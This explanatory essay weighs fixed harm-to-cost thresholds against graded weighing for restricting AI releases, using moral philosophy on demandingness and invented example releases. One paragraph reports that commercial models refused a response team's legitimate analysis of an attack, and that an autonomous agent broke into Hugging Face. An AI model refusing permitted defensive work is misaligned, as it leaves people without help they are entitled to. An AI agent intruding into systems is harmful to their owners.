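# Fixed thresholds and graded weighing in deciding when AI developers must restrict deployment

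## What is weighed when a release is restricted

Companies that develop AI models also decide who may use them, in what form and from what date. A capable model can benefit many people but also help a few do serious harm, for instance when criminals use it to break into computer systems. If the likely harm is grave enough, the developer may have a duty to delay, limit or cancel the release. That duty can come from morality, law or the company's own published policy. It needs a trigger, because almost any release carries some risk and almost any limit on a release disadvantages somebody.

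A fixed threshold would require a developer to restrict deployment only once the harm prevented reaches a set multiple of the burden the restriction imposes. Graded weighing would instead compare harm and burden by degrees, so that a stronger case brings a stricter demand, with no single cutoff. The choice matters in practice. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

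### Forms of restriction and their price

A restriction is any limit on a release, including a pause, a delay, access for selected users only, or a refusal to deploy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the researcher Irene Solaiman's scale of model openness. The scale runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and access through an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers) to downloadable weights and full openness. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

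Developers can also control when different groups get access to a model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a "defender-first window", in which selected organisations get a model early so that they can repair their systems before the public release. Past delays have varied widely. OpenAI published the largest weights of its language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, while the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Hosted access is easier to reverse than publishing weights, because a developer can monitor and withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights that other people have copied.

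The harms of a restriction include lost sales for the developer and perhaps the loss of its lead over competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that his company has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the claim and replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

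Restricting a release also deprives people who would have gained from the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and argues that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits" while building it too fast is reckless. He sells the technology, so his forecast deserves some caution, but smaller benefits count too. Commey describes what happened in July 2026 after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

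### Two meanings of "safety cost"

People use "safety cost" to mean either the harm expected from a deployment or the money, time and opportunities given up to avoid that harm. Someone who puts a model's safety cost at $1bn might therefore be giving a reason to restrict it or a reason to release it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates the question of how to weigh an activity's harms against its benefits from the question of how much the burden of reducing the risk should count. The distinction is clearest for partial measures. A filter that blocks dangerous requests takes engineering time and annoys some legitimate users, but it preserves most of the model's benefits. The two questions are harder to separate when a developer refuses to deploy a model, because losing the model's benefits is most of the burden.

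*Expected harm averted* is the harm that a restriction would prevent, weighted by its probability. If a restriction cuts the chance of a $21bn disaster from 12 percent to 2 percent, it averts $2.1bn of expected harm. The *cost of restriction* is the developer's own loss plus the benefits that other people forgo.

Harm that would happen anyway does not count as averted, and excluding it can considerably reduce the estimate of harm a restriction prevents. In Commey's model, attackers and defenders who are denied a model look for substitutes, such as stolen weights or a competitor's product, and find them at a constant average rate. The baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, so the chance that they have an adequate substitute after one year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or about 61 percent. Any harm they do with it is not averted by the restriction. For defenders, the rate is 0.70 a year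 and the chance of having a substitute after one year is about 50 percent. Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them, but they show how a restriction can hold back defenders for longer than the attackers it is aimed at.

The same reasoning underlies the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which competitors' models are already available. Koessler and colleagues favour it where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, though they warn that the choice of baseline is open to dispute. If the baseline may include models that developers expect from rivals, each developer can justify a reckless release by citing the reckless releases it expects from others.

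### The harm-to-cost ratio

The *harm-to-cost ratio* compares the two quantities:

harm-to-cost ratio = expected harm averted ÷ (developer's own loss + benefits other people forgo)

The ratio of harm averted to cost depends on whether an item is subtracted from the harm or added to the cost. Suppose that a restriction averts $2.3bn of attacks and costs $1bn in lost sales and services, but also lets through $0.2bn of other attacks that defenders could have stopped with the model. Subtracting the $0.2bn from the harm averted gives a ratio of 2.1, while adding it to the cost gives 1.92. Both methods always give the same result on whether the ratio exceeds 1, but they can give different results for any other threshold, such as 2. Under the definitions above, lost protection is a benefit that other people forgo, so it belongs in the cost.

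The developer's own losses from a restriction are counted separately from other people's because the two raise different moral questions. A developer arguing that a duty is too demanding can point to its own losses, but it cannot describe a patient's missed treatment as its own sacrifice, although the patient's loss may be an excellent reason against the restriction. The two kinds of loss also motivate different people. In Commey's model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus whatever share of the harm it has to bear, and ignores the benefits to outsiders. Such a laboratory may release too freely, because third parties bear the rest of the harm. It may also restrict too much, because controlled access protects its subscription income while other people lose the use of the model.

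### The threshold standard and three invented releases

The *required ratio* is the harm-to-cost ratio at which a standard makes restriction obligatory. A *threshold standard* fixes this ratio in advance, so restriction is obligatory at or above it but not below it. A required ratio of 1 amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A higher ratio favours release, since the harm averted must be some multiple of the cost. A ratio below 1 favours caution, because the developer may have to restrict even when the cost exceeds the harm averted.

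Three invented releases allow standards to be compared on the same numbers. In each, the developer bears one fifth of the loss from restriction and other people bear the rest.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | $2.1bn | $1.9bn | $210bn |
| Cost of restriction | $1bn | $1bn | $100bn |
| Developer's own loss | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $20bn |
| Benefits other people forgo | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | $80bn |
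| Harm-to-cost ratio | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Restriction obligatory at a required ratio of 2? | Yes | No | Yes |

All these figures are made up, including the required ratio of 2, and real estimates of harm would be far less certain. Putting harms in money is also a simplification, because it assumes that deaths, stolen savings and delayed medicines can be measured on one scale. Koessler and colleagues list the value of a human life among the judgements that make acceptable risk levels hard to set.

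Releases A and B differ only by $0.2bn in expected harm, yet the developer must restrict A and may release B. Comparing them tests whether so small a difference should change the verdict. Releases A and C have the same ratio and the same verdict, but restricting C costs the developer $20bn, compared with $0.2bn for A, and other people also give up a hundred times as much. Comparing these two tests whether the size of the cost matters when the ratio is the same.

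The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Measured against the developer's own loss alone, the ratios rise to 10.5 for A and C and 9.5 for B, so a standard that ignored everyone else's lost benefits would require restriction in all three cases at a required ratio of 2. A developer acting only in its own interest would restrict release A even without a duty to do so if it had to pay for just under a tenth of the harm, because it would lose more by releasing than by restricting. If it paid for none of the harm, it would save $0.2bn by releasing.

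### Where degrees can enter

A *graded standard* departs from the threshold standard in at least one of four places.

The **required ratio** can vary from case to case. A standard might set a lower ratio where lives are at stake than where only property is, or it might use a *rising ratio*, which grows with the size of the sacrifice. If the required ratio were 2 for a restriction costing $1bn and 3 for one costing $100bn, the developer would have to restrict A but not C.

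**The amount of restriction.** Developers can usually choose something between full release and none. Suppose that the restriction in release A is a three-month delay. The first month might avert $1.5bn of harm at a cost of $0.3bn, and the next two months only $0.6bn more at a further cost of $0.7bn. The full delay would then avert $2.10 of harm per dollar of cost, but the last two months would avert less than $0.90 per dollar. A standard that grades the amount of restriction would require only the first month, whereas an all-or-nothing test would require all three. Using more than one threshold also makes a rule partly graded. Koessler and colleagues describe rules with two thresholds, which sort risks into three groups: those that are unacceptable under any circumstances, those that are acceptable with specified safety measures, and those that need no further measures. Each threshold is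 still sharp, but crossing it changes what is required by less than crossing a single all-or-nothing threshold would.

The duty can stay all-or-nothing while the blame or the penalty varies with the seriousness of the failure. At a required ratio of 2, a developer that released A and one that released C would both have breached the same duty, but the first would have exceeded the limit by $0.1bn of harm and the second by $10bn. A fine proportional to the excess would be a hundred times larger for C. It would also make the difference in penalty between A and B small, since A's developer would pay a low fine and B's would pay nothing.

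A board or regulator can weigh the benefits and risks of each case without fixing a ratio between them beforehand. In its 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, Google promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It did not give a number for "substantially". This kind of weighing can still end in a yes or no, since the model is either released on a given day or not. A threshold standard requires the ratio to be fixed before anyone looks at the case, so a yes-or-no decision alone does not show that one was used.

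Lawmakers and companies can combine these options with each other and with fixed thresholds. For example, a law could set one required ratio for everyone and scale its fines, or a company could use a fixed threshold to trigger a board meeting and leave the decision to the board.

### Risk ceilings and capability thresholds

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for several rules that have little to do with a ratio of harm to cost. One threshold in shipping does rest on a ratio. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators set a target for how much benefit to society it takes to outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators derived the target from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and estimated the benefits from company revenues. Revenue looks like a doubtful measure of AI's benefits, because it may not reflect gains such as fundamental scientific advances.

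A *risk ceiling* is a maximum permitted level of risk, regardless of the activity's benefits. Koessler and colleagues call such limits "risk thresholds". In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, however much electricity the plant supplies. Regulators may well consider benefits when they set the ceiling, but they do not weigh them again for each plant.

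A ceiling can be stricter or looser than a ratio test. If the restrictions in releases A, B and C would remove all the risk, a ceiling of $1.5bn of expected harm would rule out releasing any of them unrestricted, including B, which passes the ratio test. But the same ceiling would allow an unrestricted release with $10m of expected harm, even though a $1m precaution might remove all of that harm, a ratio of 10.

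A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. Amodei has proposed that models reaching certain capability levels should not be trained or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger from a model that can help design a toxin also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of what a model can do are more dependable than estimates of the resulting harm. They would use risk ceilings to help set those thresholds.

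## How large a sacrifice morality can require

Moral philosophers have long argued about something close to the required ratio, which is how much good an act must do for other people before somebody has a duty to make the sacrifice it requires. Most of their examples are about individuals who can save a stranger by giving up money, time or part of their body. Their theories differ on how high the ratio should be and whether it should stay the same as the sacrifice grows.

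### Singer's drowning child

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it while poverty, a cyclone and a civil war were killing people in East Bengal and had turned at least nine million into refugees. He thought richer nations could prevent most of the further suffering but had not decided to do so.

Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but that hardly matters next to a child's death, so he ought to pull the child out. He proposed two principles that would explain this duty. The stronger one requires people to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". The weaker one applies only to very bad things and lets people refuse to help if they would have to sacrifice "anything morally significant".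 Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, a summary by an organisation that promotes charitable giving, treats the stronger principle as his core argument.

Under the stronger principle, a well-off person would have to keep giving until another donation would hurt them about as much as it helped the recipient, so the required ratio of benefit to harm is about 1. By that point, the giver might be nearly as poor as the recipient.

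The weaker principle is harder to interpret. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, ask what makes a sacrifice *morally* significant. Selling an apartment to pay for a sick child's treatment is a significant sacrifice, but it is unclear whether it is morally significant in a way that losing $100 is not. If "morally significant" just means "more than a person has to give up", the term cannot help anyone work out how much that is.

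The pond case also supports much less than either principle. The rescuer only muddies some clothes and perhaps misses the start of a meeting, so a rule that people must help when they would sacrifice very little would explain the duty equally well. Supporting Singer's stronger principle would require a case in which someone must clearly give up something like both legs to save the child, and few people think there is clearly such a duty.

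Other critics accept the duty to save the child in the pond but deny that it extends to famine relief, where the victims are far away and many other people could help. One of their examples is a person who passes a drowning child while hurrying to make a donation that would save two lives. If rescue were just one way of doing good, this person should keep going. Many people think the person should stop, which suggests that the duty to rescue someone in an emergency is stronger than the general duty to give.

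### The demandingness objection

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, counting everybody equally. On this view, it is wrong to watch television for an evening if volunteering at a food bank would do more good, and wrong to volunteer there if delivering medical aid abroad would do more good still. The view also requires a person to die if that is the only way to save two strangers. Critics object that this asks too much, and they want room for supererogatory acts, which are admirable but go beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* surveys the replies to this demandingness objection.

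The objection concerns only what the person with the duty would lose. If someone declines to die for two strangers, the strangers' deaths are terrible losses, but they do not make the permission to decline too demanding. Counting them that way would bring back the impartial comparison the objection was meant to limit.

Some consequentialists reply that their view is less demanding than it looks, because people know best how to help themselves and those close to them. This is partly true, but nobody needs special knowledge to see that two lives are more than one, or that $1,000 does more for a starving family than for a comfortable one. Others accept that morality is very demanding and say the fault lies with people who fall short of it.

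Another response is to weaken the duty itself. Under a "satisficing" view, people need only do enough good, for instance two thirds of the most they could do. But this view ignores how much a person must sacrifice. Someone who could save six drowning people by pressing one button would be allowed to press another that saves only four, letting two die for no reason. Yet someone who could save the six only by dying might still have to die to save four of them. A limit on sacrifice therefore has to compare the good done with what the person gives up to do it.

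### Scheffler's multiplier

In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own good more weight than other people's, up to some limit. If M is the largest extra weight they may use, a person has to help only if

benefit to others > M × cost to the helper

With M = 1, a person must help whenever others would gain more than that person would lose, as consequentialism requires. Scheffler suggested that M might be as high as 10. At that value, someone who would lose 3 units of wellbeing by helping could refuse if others would gain no more than 30 units, but would have to help if others would gain 31. If all lives count equally, a person could save their own life rather than the lives of ten strangers, but would have to give it up to save eleven. This is a threshold standard with a required ratio of M, except that the formula still allows refusal when the ratio is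 exactly M.

The formula measures wellbeing rather than money. Giving away $1,000 might lower a well-off donor's wellbeing by 1 unit and raise a hungry family's by 50, so the donor would have to give it even with M at 10. The multiplier can also depend on who needs help. If a parent may weigh their own good ten times as heavily as a stranger's, but their duty to their own child is five times as strong as their duty to a stranger, they may weigh their own good only twice as heavily as the child's.

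Scheffler defended the permission by pointing out that people see the world from a personal point of view as well as an impersonal one. From the personal point of view, their own projects matter more because they are theirs, and he thought morality should reflect both perspectives. Other philosophers argue that our bodies and time would not really belong to us if we had to give them up whenever someone else would benefit slightly more.

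In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan defends a very demanding duty to do good and challenges anyone who thinks people may favor their own projects to justify that permission. He argues that every plausible theory includes some duty to promote the good, and that nobody has given an adequate reason for limiting it. Appeals to a personal point of view may only restate the permission. People do care more about their own projects, but that alone does not show that they may act on this preference when others would lose more.

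Kagan's challenge assumes that the permission needs a deeper justification. A defender can reply that nobody is required to die to save two strangers, and that this is more certain than any theory offered to explain it. That reply is reasonable, but it does not help to set M. Even if Scheffler is right about the personal point of view, his argument supports only some extra weight and does not determine whether that weight should be five, ten or fifty.

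Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, similarly objects that satisficing offers no way to work out where its threshold should lie. He proposes instead that an act is wrong if a morally better one is available for a reasonable extra sacrifice by the person acting, with an exception for people who choose to sacrifice only their own interests. This avoids an arbitrary number, but somebody still has to judge which sacrifices are reasonable.

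### Weighted permissions

Kagan also raised a more technical problem, which arises if a person's reason to promote everyone's good and their reason to promote their own are both *requiring* reasons, so that the person must act on whichever is stronger. If the personal reason is ten times as strong for each unit of good, the two reasons balance only when others would gain exactly ten times what the person would lose. Helping is wrong if others would gain nine times as much, and refusing is wrong if they would gain eleven times as much. The person therefore has a choice at only one exact ratio, although the theory was meant to give them a choice across a wide range.

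Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, held that such reasons cannot be compared precisely, so in a range of cases neither reason is stronger and the person may act on either. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert objected in 2012 that this makes the freedom to refuse depend on an obscure claim about vagueness. It seems odd that people would lose that freedom if the moral facts turned out to be perfectly precise.

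Hurka and Shubert instead gave weight to a permission, which can make an act allowable but never obligatory. If a person's permission to protect one unit of their own good outweighs a duty to give others ten units, it also outweighs the weaker duty to give them seven or nine. The person may still help in all these cases, because a permission does not count against helping. The cutoff can therefore be exactly ten and still leave the person a range of cases in which to choose, not just one.

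| Gain to others per unit of cost to the helper | Two requiring reasons | Duty and weighted permission |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Must refuse | May help or refuse |
| 9 | Must refuse | May help or refuse |
| 10 | May help or refuse | May help or refuse |
| 11 | Must help | Must help |

Release B gives an example with smaller numbers. Suppose the developer would bear the whole $1bn cost of the restriction, which would avert $1.9bn of harm, and may give its own losses twice their normal weight. With two requiring reasons, the developer would have to release the model, because its $1bn loss would count as $2bn. With a weighted permission, it could release or restrict. The second result is much more plausible, since it would be strange to forbid a company from making a sacrifice that does more good than it costs.

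Hurka also wrote the encyclopedia entry, as Philosophie.ch's *Thomas Hurka* records, so its favourable account of weighted permissions partly defends his own position. He does acknowledge the objection that a permission to pursue one's own good does not supply the special reason many philosophers think people have to look after themselves. On their view, someone who throws away a chance of happiness makes a mistake.

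People also seem free to give up more than others gain. Lazar's example is someone who could take a holiday in Fiji or pay for another person's holiday in Belgium, and who would enjoy Fiji appreciably more than the other person would enjoy Belgium. Paying for the other person's holiday would produce less good overall, but it does not seem wrong. Hurka and Shubert can allow for this by adding a second permission, which lets people give their own good somewhat less weight than other people's.

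### A ratio that rises with the sacrifice

A single multiplier applies the same ratio whether a person stands to lose an hour's comfort or a leg. Tim Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer have each suggested that a person's own good should get more extra weight when they have more at stake. In the encyclopedia's illustration, a person may refuse to suffer a headache unless the benefit to others is at least five times as great, but may refuse to lose their legs or their life unless the benefit is twenty or thirty times as great.

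If a headache counts as 1 unit of harm and a lost limb as 1,000, the person must accept the headache once others would gain 5 units, but need not give up the limb until others would gain 20,000. With a fixed ratio of 5, they would have to give up the limb for a gain of only 5,000. A rising ratio changes gradually with the harm, but every case still has a sharp cutoff, so the person may keep the limb at a gain of 19,999 units but not at 20,000.

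Philosophers have turned to rising ratios partly because of a worry they attribute to Helen Frowe, among others, who doubts that any single weighting gives acceptable results in every case. With M at 10, a person must die to save eleven strangers, which many people would find too demanding. Raising M to 100 removes that duty but also lets someone refuse to bear a headache that would spare a stranger an injury 90 times as bad. A rising ratio can use a low number for the headache and a high one for the death. It cannot help if two cases involve the same sacrifice and the same benefit but different verdicts still seem right.

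Some sacrifices may be so great that nobody ever has to make them. For example, a person might never have a duty to be tortured to death, however many lives it would save. In the formula, M would become infinite above a certain level of sacrifice. This is far stronger than claiming that M rises, because if M stays finite, some benefit is always large enough to require the sacrifice.

Both fixed and rising ratios need a baseline from which to measure the sacrifice. Lazar describes a person who could enter a burning building and save five people but would suffer moderate burns, which he assumes is too much to require. Once inside, the person could save five more people and suffer only some light bruising in addition. Saving only the first five is heroic compared with staying outside, but it looks wrong compared with saving all ten, because saving the other five would require so little extra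 sacrifice. Lazar suspects that the conventional view takes staying outside as the baseline, though he thinks the truth is more complicated.

A developer could face the same problem with a partial restriction. It might have no duty to delay a model, but if it chose to delay and could avert much more harm by also adding a filter at little extra cost, that cost would be a weak excuse for leaving the filter out.

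### Repeated demands

Modest sacrifices can add up to an enormous one. In Oxford University Press' *When can you refuse to rescue?*, Pummer imagines that someone can save a distant drowning stranger by giving up a little money or time to press a button. Every hour after that, another stranger is drowning and can be saved the same way. Pummer thinks the person must press the button if there is only one stranger, but need not press it every hour for the rest of their life. Giving to charity can be similar, because after a $1,000 donation there is always another person whom the next $1,000 could save.

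A fixed ratio gives this person no relief. If every rescue does at least ten times as much good as it costs, the whole series does too:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≥ 10 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here b is the benefit of each rescue, c is the sacrifice it requires and n is the number of rescues. The test gives the same result whether the person applies it to one rescue or to a lifetime of them, so they never reach a point at which they may stop. Raising the required ratio as the sacrifice in each separate act grows does not create such a point, because each rescue still requires only a small sacrifice.

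A cap on lifetime sacrifice would let the person stop, but it would also excuse too much. Once they reached the cap, they could refuse to spend even $1 to save a child drowning in front of them.

Pummer's solution is to let the required ratio rise with the total a person has sacrificed or will sacrifice over their life. According to a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lifetime costs strengthen people's permission not to help. Like Hurka and Shubert, Pummer distinguishes reasons that can make an act obligatory from reasons that can only make it permissible, and he puts the costs of helping in the second group.

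Suppose the required ratio of benefit to cost starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every unit of wellbeing the person has already sacrificed. If each rescue costs 1 unit and brings 100 units of benefit, the person must carry out 91 rescues but may refuse the 92nd, for which the required ratio is 101. If the 92nd rescue instead costs only 0.01 units and brings the same benefit, its ratio is 10,000 and the person must carry it out. Under this rule, people who have sacrificed a great deal may refuse some further rescues, but not those that bring the same benefit at trivial cost.

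The rule would need an upper limit. Otherwise someone who had sacrificed enough could refuse to dirty their clothes to save a life, which Hurka thinks nobody may do. He also considers someone who has repeatedly and wrongly put themselves first. That person might have to help when the benefit is only nine times the cost, although someone with a better record could refuse. But even a very selfish past would not oblige anyone to die for two strangers.

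Pummer thinks that a person must give up an hour to save a life but need not give up a decade, and he admits that the cutoff between them is unclear. The total a person must give also depends on what they have, since those with plenty of money and wellbeing can owe more over their lives. If someone must devote at least 10 percent of their lifetime resources to helping strangers, they presumably need not spend their first adult years doing nothing else. They may decline to help now if they can reasonably expect to have given enough by the end of their life.

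That flexibility has some awkward results. Someone who gave far more than they owed in their twenties might be allowed to relax for the rest of their life. Most people also feel that giving generously to charity doesn't permit someone to let a stranger drown in front of them to avoid a small further sacrifice. Pummer shares this intuition but asks whether it has a rational defence.

### A moderate limit

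Barry and Øverland argue that people must prevent something very bad from happening to someone else if the sacrifice is moderate relative to what the other person stands to lose. They deny that any precise amount is owed for a child's life and rely on the ordinary meaning of "moderate". Enduring a haircut or a kick in the leg is a minimal sacrifice, which a person clearly must make to save a child. Losing a finger is a moderate sacrifice, which they think a person should probably make, with a possible exception for a pianist. They consider losing an arm or a leg too much to require.

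Barry and Øverland test how large a sacrifice morality can require by imagining a deserted hospital where a surgeon can save a dying child only by making a serum from a human limb. A passing traveller could provide one. They think the traveller may refuse, even though a limb matters much less than a child's life. They also think no one may force the traveller to give up the limb.

Singer's supporters have a case that seems to point the other way. In an example by the philosopher Peter Unger, Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti. A runaway trolley will kill a child unless Bob diverts it onto a track where it will destroy the car. Singer reports that people almost always think Bob acts badly if he saves the car.

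Barry and Øverland agree, but they compare it with a second case. Bob is banking online when he overhears his neighbours discussing their dying son. He could pay for the boy's transport and treatment with one click, but this would use up most of his retirement savings. Bob knows that nobody else will pay. Barry and Øverland think he may keep the money, and they say that a great many people seem to agree.

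The financial loss and the life at stake are much the same in both cases. If both verdicts are right, no ratio based only on those two quantities can be correct, whether it is fixed or rises with the financial loss. Barry and Øverland explain the different verdicts partly by *undue risk*. Bob was imprudent to put his savings into a car and take it out on the road, so he has a weaker claim to protect them by letting a child die.

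They also think people judge such cases differently if they expect others to share the cost. In a third example, Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it onto his new house, in which he has invested most of his savings. They doubt that he must do this if he bears the whole loss himself, but think he may have to if others will compensate him. People who want to blame Bob for refusing should therefore be willing to pay towards the house. If Alice is the only person willing to contribute, she would have to split the loss equally with Bob, not offer just a hundredth of it because 99 other people ought to pay as well.

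The evidence for this is intuitions about invented cases, and Singer could say that people are too lenient towards Bob at his computer. Barry and Øverland also sketch an argument that depends less on intuitions. They ask what rule people would agree to if they knew how likely they were to need help or to have to give it, but not which position they would end up in. Such people would want protection, but also to get on with their own lives. If the rule required more than moderate sacrifices, potential rescuers would start to avoid people in need, and fewer victims might get help. This is a practical reason for a limit, though how low it should be depends on how strongly people would react.

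Under a moderate limit, morality could still require affluent people to give much more than they do now, if they have effective ways to help. Under Singer's own public standard, from 2009, people who earn between $105,000 and $148,000 a year should donate 5 percent of their income, plus a growing share of any income above that range. Barry and Øverland think their principle would support at least this much. They assume that the rescuer did not cause the danger, and say that someone who had pushed the child into the pond would have to make a much larger sacrifice.

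### Releases A and C as one agent's sacrifice

Releases A and C both have a harm-to-cost ratio of 2.1, so a rule can treat them differently only if the required ratio rises with the size of the sacrifice and the whole cost of each restriction counts as one agent's sacrifice. The earlier example, with a required ratio of 2 at $1bn and 3 at $100bn, fits a rule that adds 0.5 each time the sacrifice grows tenfold.

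| | Release A | Release C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restriction | $1bn | $100bn |
| Expected harm averted | $2.1bn | $210bn |
| Required ratio | 2 | 3 |
| Harm averted needed for a duty to restrict | $2bn | $300bn |
| Must the developer restrict? | Yes | No |

These numbers are invented, but any rule would treat the two releases differently if its required ratio were no more than 2.1 when a restriction costs $1bn and above 2.1 when it costs $100bn. Under this particular rule, a restriction with a ratio of 2.1 stops being obligatory once it costs more than about $1.6bn.

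The developer of C may therefore allow a hundred times as much expected harm as the developer of A must prevent. Restricting C would avert $110bn more harm than it would cost, compared with $1.1bn for A. Anyone who accepts a rising ratio has to hold that the size of the sacrifice justifies giving up that larger net benefit.

The result also depends on how the sacrifice is divided. Suppose the restriction on C consisted of a hundred successive steps, each averting $2.1bn of harm at a cost of $1bn. If each step were judged separately, the developer would have to take them all. On a cumulative version like Pummer's, it could stop after the first, because the second would bring its total sacrifice to $2bn and the required ratio to about 2.15. If a hundred separate agents each bore $1bn of the cost, the required ratio for each would be 2 and all of them would have to contribute. In release C as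 described, the developer bears only $20bn of the $100bn loss and other people bear the rest, so the restriction is not a $100bn sacrifice by one agent.

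## Whether being required is a matter of degree

Fixed and rising ratios both have an exact cutoff, so a difference of one dollar in harm can determine whether a developer must restrict a model. Some philosophers think no moral cutoff could be that sharp, and a few conclude that there is no cutoff at all. Others accept a cutoff but hold that acts just past it are only slightly wrong.

### The arbitrariness argument

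The argument against a cutoff has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If two releases differ only slightly in harm averted and cost, releasing one cannot differ greatly in moral status from releasing the other.
2. If there is a cutoff, some pairs of releases differ only slightly in harm and cost but greatly in moral status.
3. So there is no cutoff.

Releases A and B are meant to be such a pair, since they get opposite verdicts at a required ratio of 2. They would still get opposite verdicts if they were a thousand times closer.

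The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in a cutoff has to reject one of them. The first premise is hard to deny if harm and cost are all that matter. The second is easier to doubt, because it is true only if a wrong act is always very different from a permissible one.

People also call cutoffs arbitrary because nothing seems to explain their location. Even if A and B differ only slightly in moral status, a critic can still ask why the line is at 2 rather than 1.5 or 3.

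### Norcross's scalar consequentialism

Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that judges results by wellbeing. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) argues that utilitarians should only rank acts as better or worse, without dividing them into right and wrong.

Suppose people had a duty to give 10 percent of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12. For each of them, the higher choice would raise another $5,000. An adviser who cares about helping the poor has equal reason to persuade either of them to give more, although the lower choice would be wrong only for Smith.

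If meeting a requirement mattered in itself, it should outweigh some small loss of good. Suppose Smith and Jones are each required to give $10,000. Persuading Smith to give $10,000 instead of $9,000 should then matter more than persuading Jones to give $9,000 instead of $7,999, even though Jones's change brings in a dollar more. Norcross says no utilitarian would accept this.

The same test applies to the releases. Restricting A has a net benefit of $1.1bn and restricting B has one of $0.9bn, so persuading A's developer is worth about 22 percent more than persuading B's. If a cutoff at 2 mattered for its own sake, the difference would be larger than 22 percent.

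Norcross thinks any line between right and wrong is a convention, like giving medals to the first three runners in a race. There is a natural boundary between good and bad outcomes, but he doesn't think it has special importance either. He imagines one god choosing between a very slightly good world and a very slightly bad one, and another choosing between a slightly good world and a spectacularly good one. He thinks that if you could advise only one of them, you should advise the second. A harm-to-cost ratio of 1 is a similar boundary. Restriction does more good than harm only above it, but at 1.01 restricting is barely better than releasing.

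On this view, a doctor who goes to a remote village to fight an epidemic does better than one who stays at home, but neither has a duty to go. Morality therefore cannot be too demanding, because it includes no duties. Likewise, no developer would have a duty to restrict A, B or C, though there would be a reason to restrict each, and the reason to restrict C would be by far the strongest. Talking about right and wrong in everyday life might still be worthwhile if it leads people to behave better. In a later book, *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) adds that words like "right" and "wrong" can still express truths if their meaning depends on context.

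He aims his argument at people who are already consequentialists. *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, a paper that supports him, grants that the step from 9 to 10 percent could matter more on other theories, for instance if 10 percent were the minimum under a social rule worth upholding.

### Guidance and blame

Lang (2013), in *Should Utilitarianism Be Scalar?*, argues that the persuasion argument fails. In his main example, which *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism* describes, an adviser called Zeus can get Jones to give 20 percent of his income and Smith nothing, or get both to give 10 percent. Their incomes are equal, so Zeus is indifferent. He ignores that both men act rightly only in the second case, but he also ignores that Jones's giving 20 percent is better than his giving 10 percent. If Zeus's indifference shows that right and wrong are not fundamental, it seems to show the same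 about better and worse, which would leave Norcross with neither distinction as fundamental.

The paper replies that Zeus could care about how good each gift is and still be indifferent, because these comparisons do not favour either option overall. If he cared about right acts as such, he would prefer the option with two of them. This answers the Zeus example well, but Lang also has a more general objection. He thinks that once scalar utilitarians accept that better results give people reasons to act, they cannot easily avoid judging what people ought to do.

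Norcross accepts that there are such reasons but denies that they amount to commands. If he judges that cauliflower is better for him than pizza, that influences what he eats, and more so if the difference is large. Critics reply that this is too weak. In an example by Tim Mulgan, Achilles, who knows how many people are poor, can leave a locked room only by typing a number into a computer. The computer will then lift that many people out of poverty without making him worse off. The philosopher Rob Lawlor objects that a scalar utilitarian can only tell Achilles that typing the full number is the best option, even though Achilles has a conclusive reason to type it. *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism* tries to answer this objection by allowing demands that compare options, such as a demand to type the full number rather than a smaller one.

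The example is easy because Achilles loses nothing, whereas A's developer would lose money by restricting deployment. The developer may already accept that restricting is better by $1.1bn. It wants to know whether it may refuse anyway, which ranking the options does not determine.

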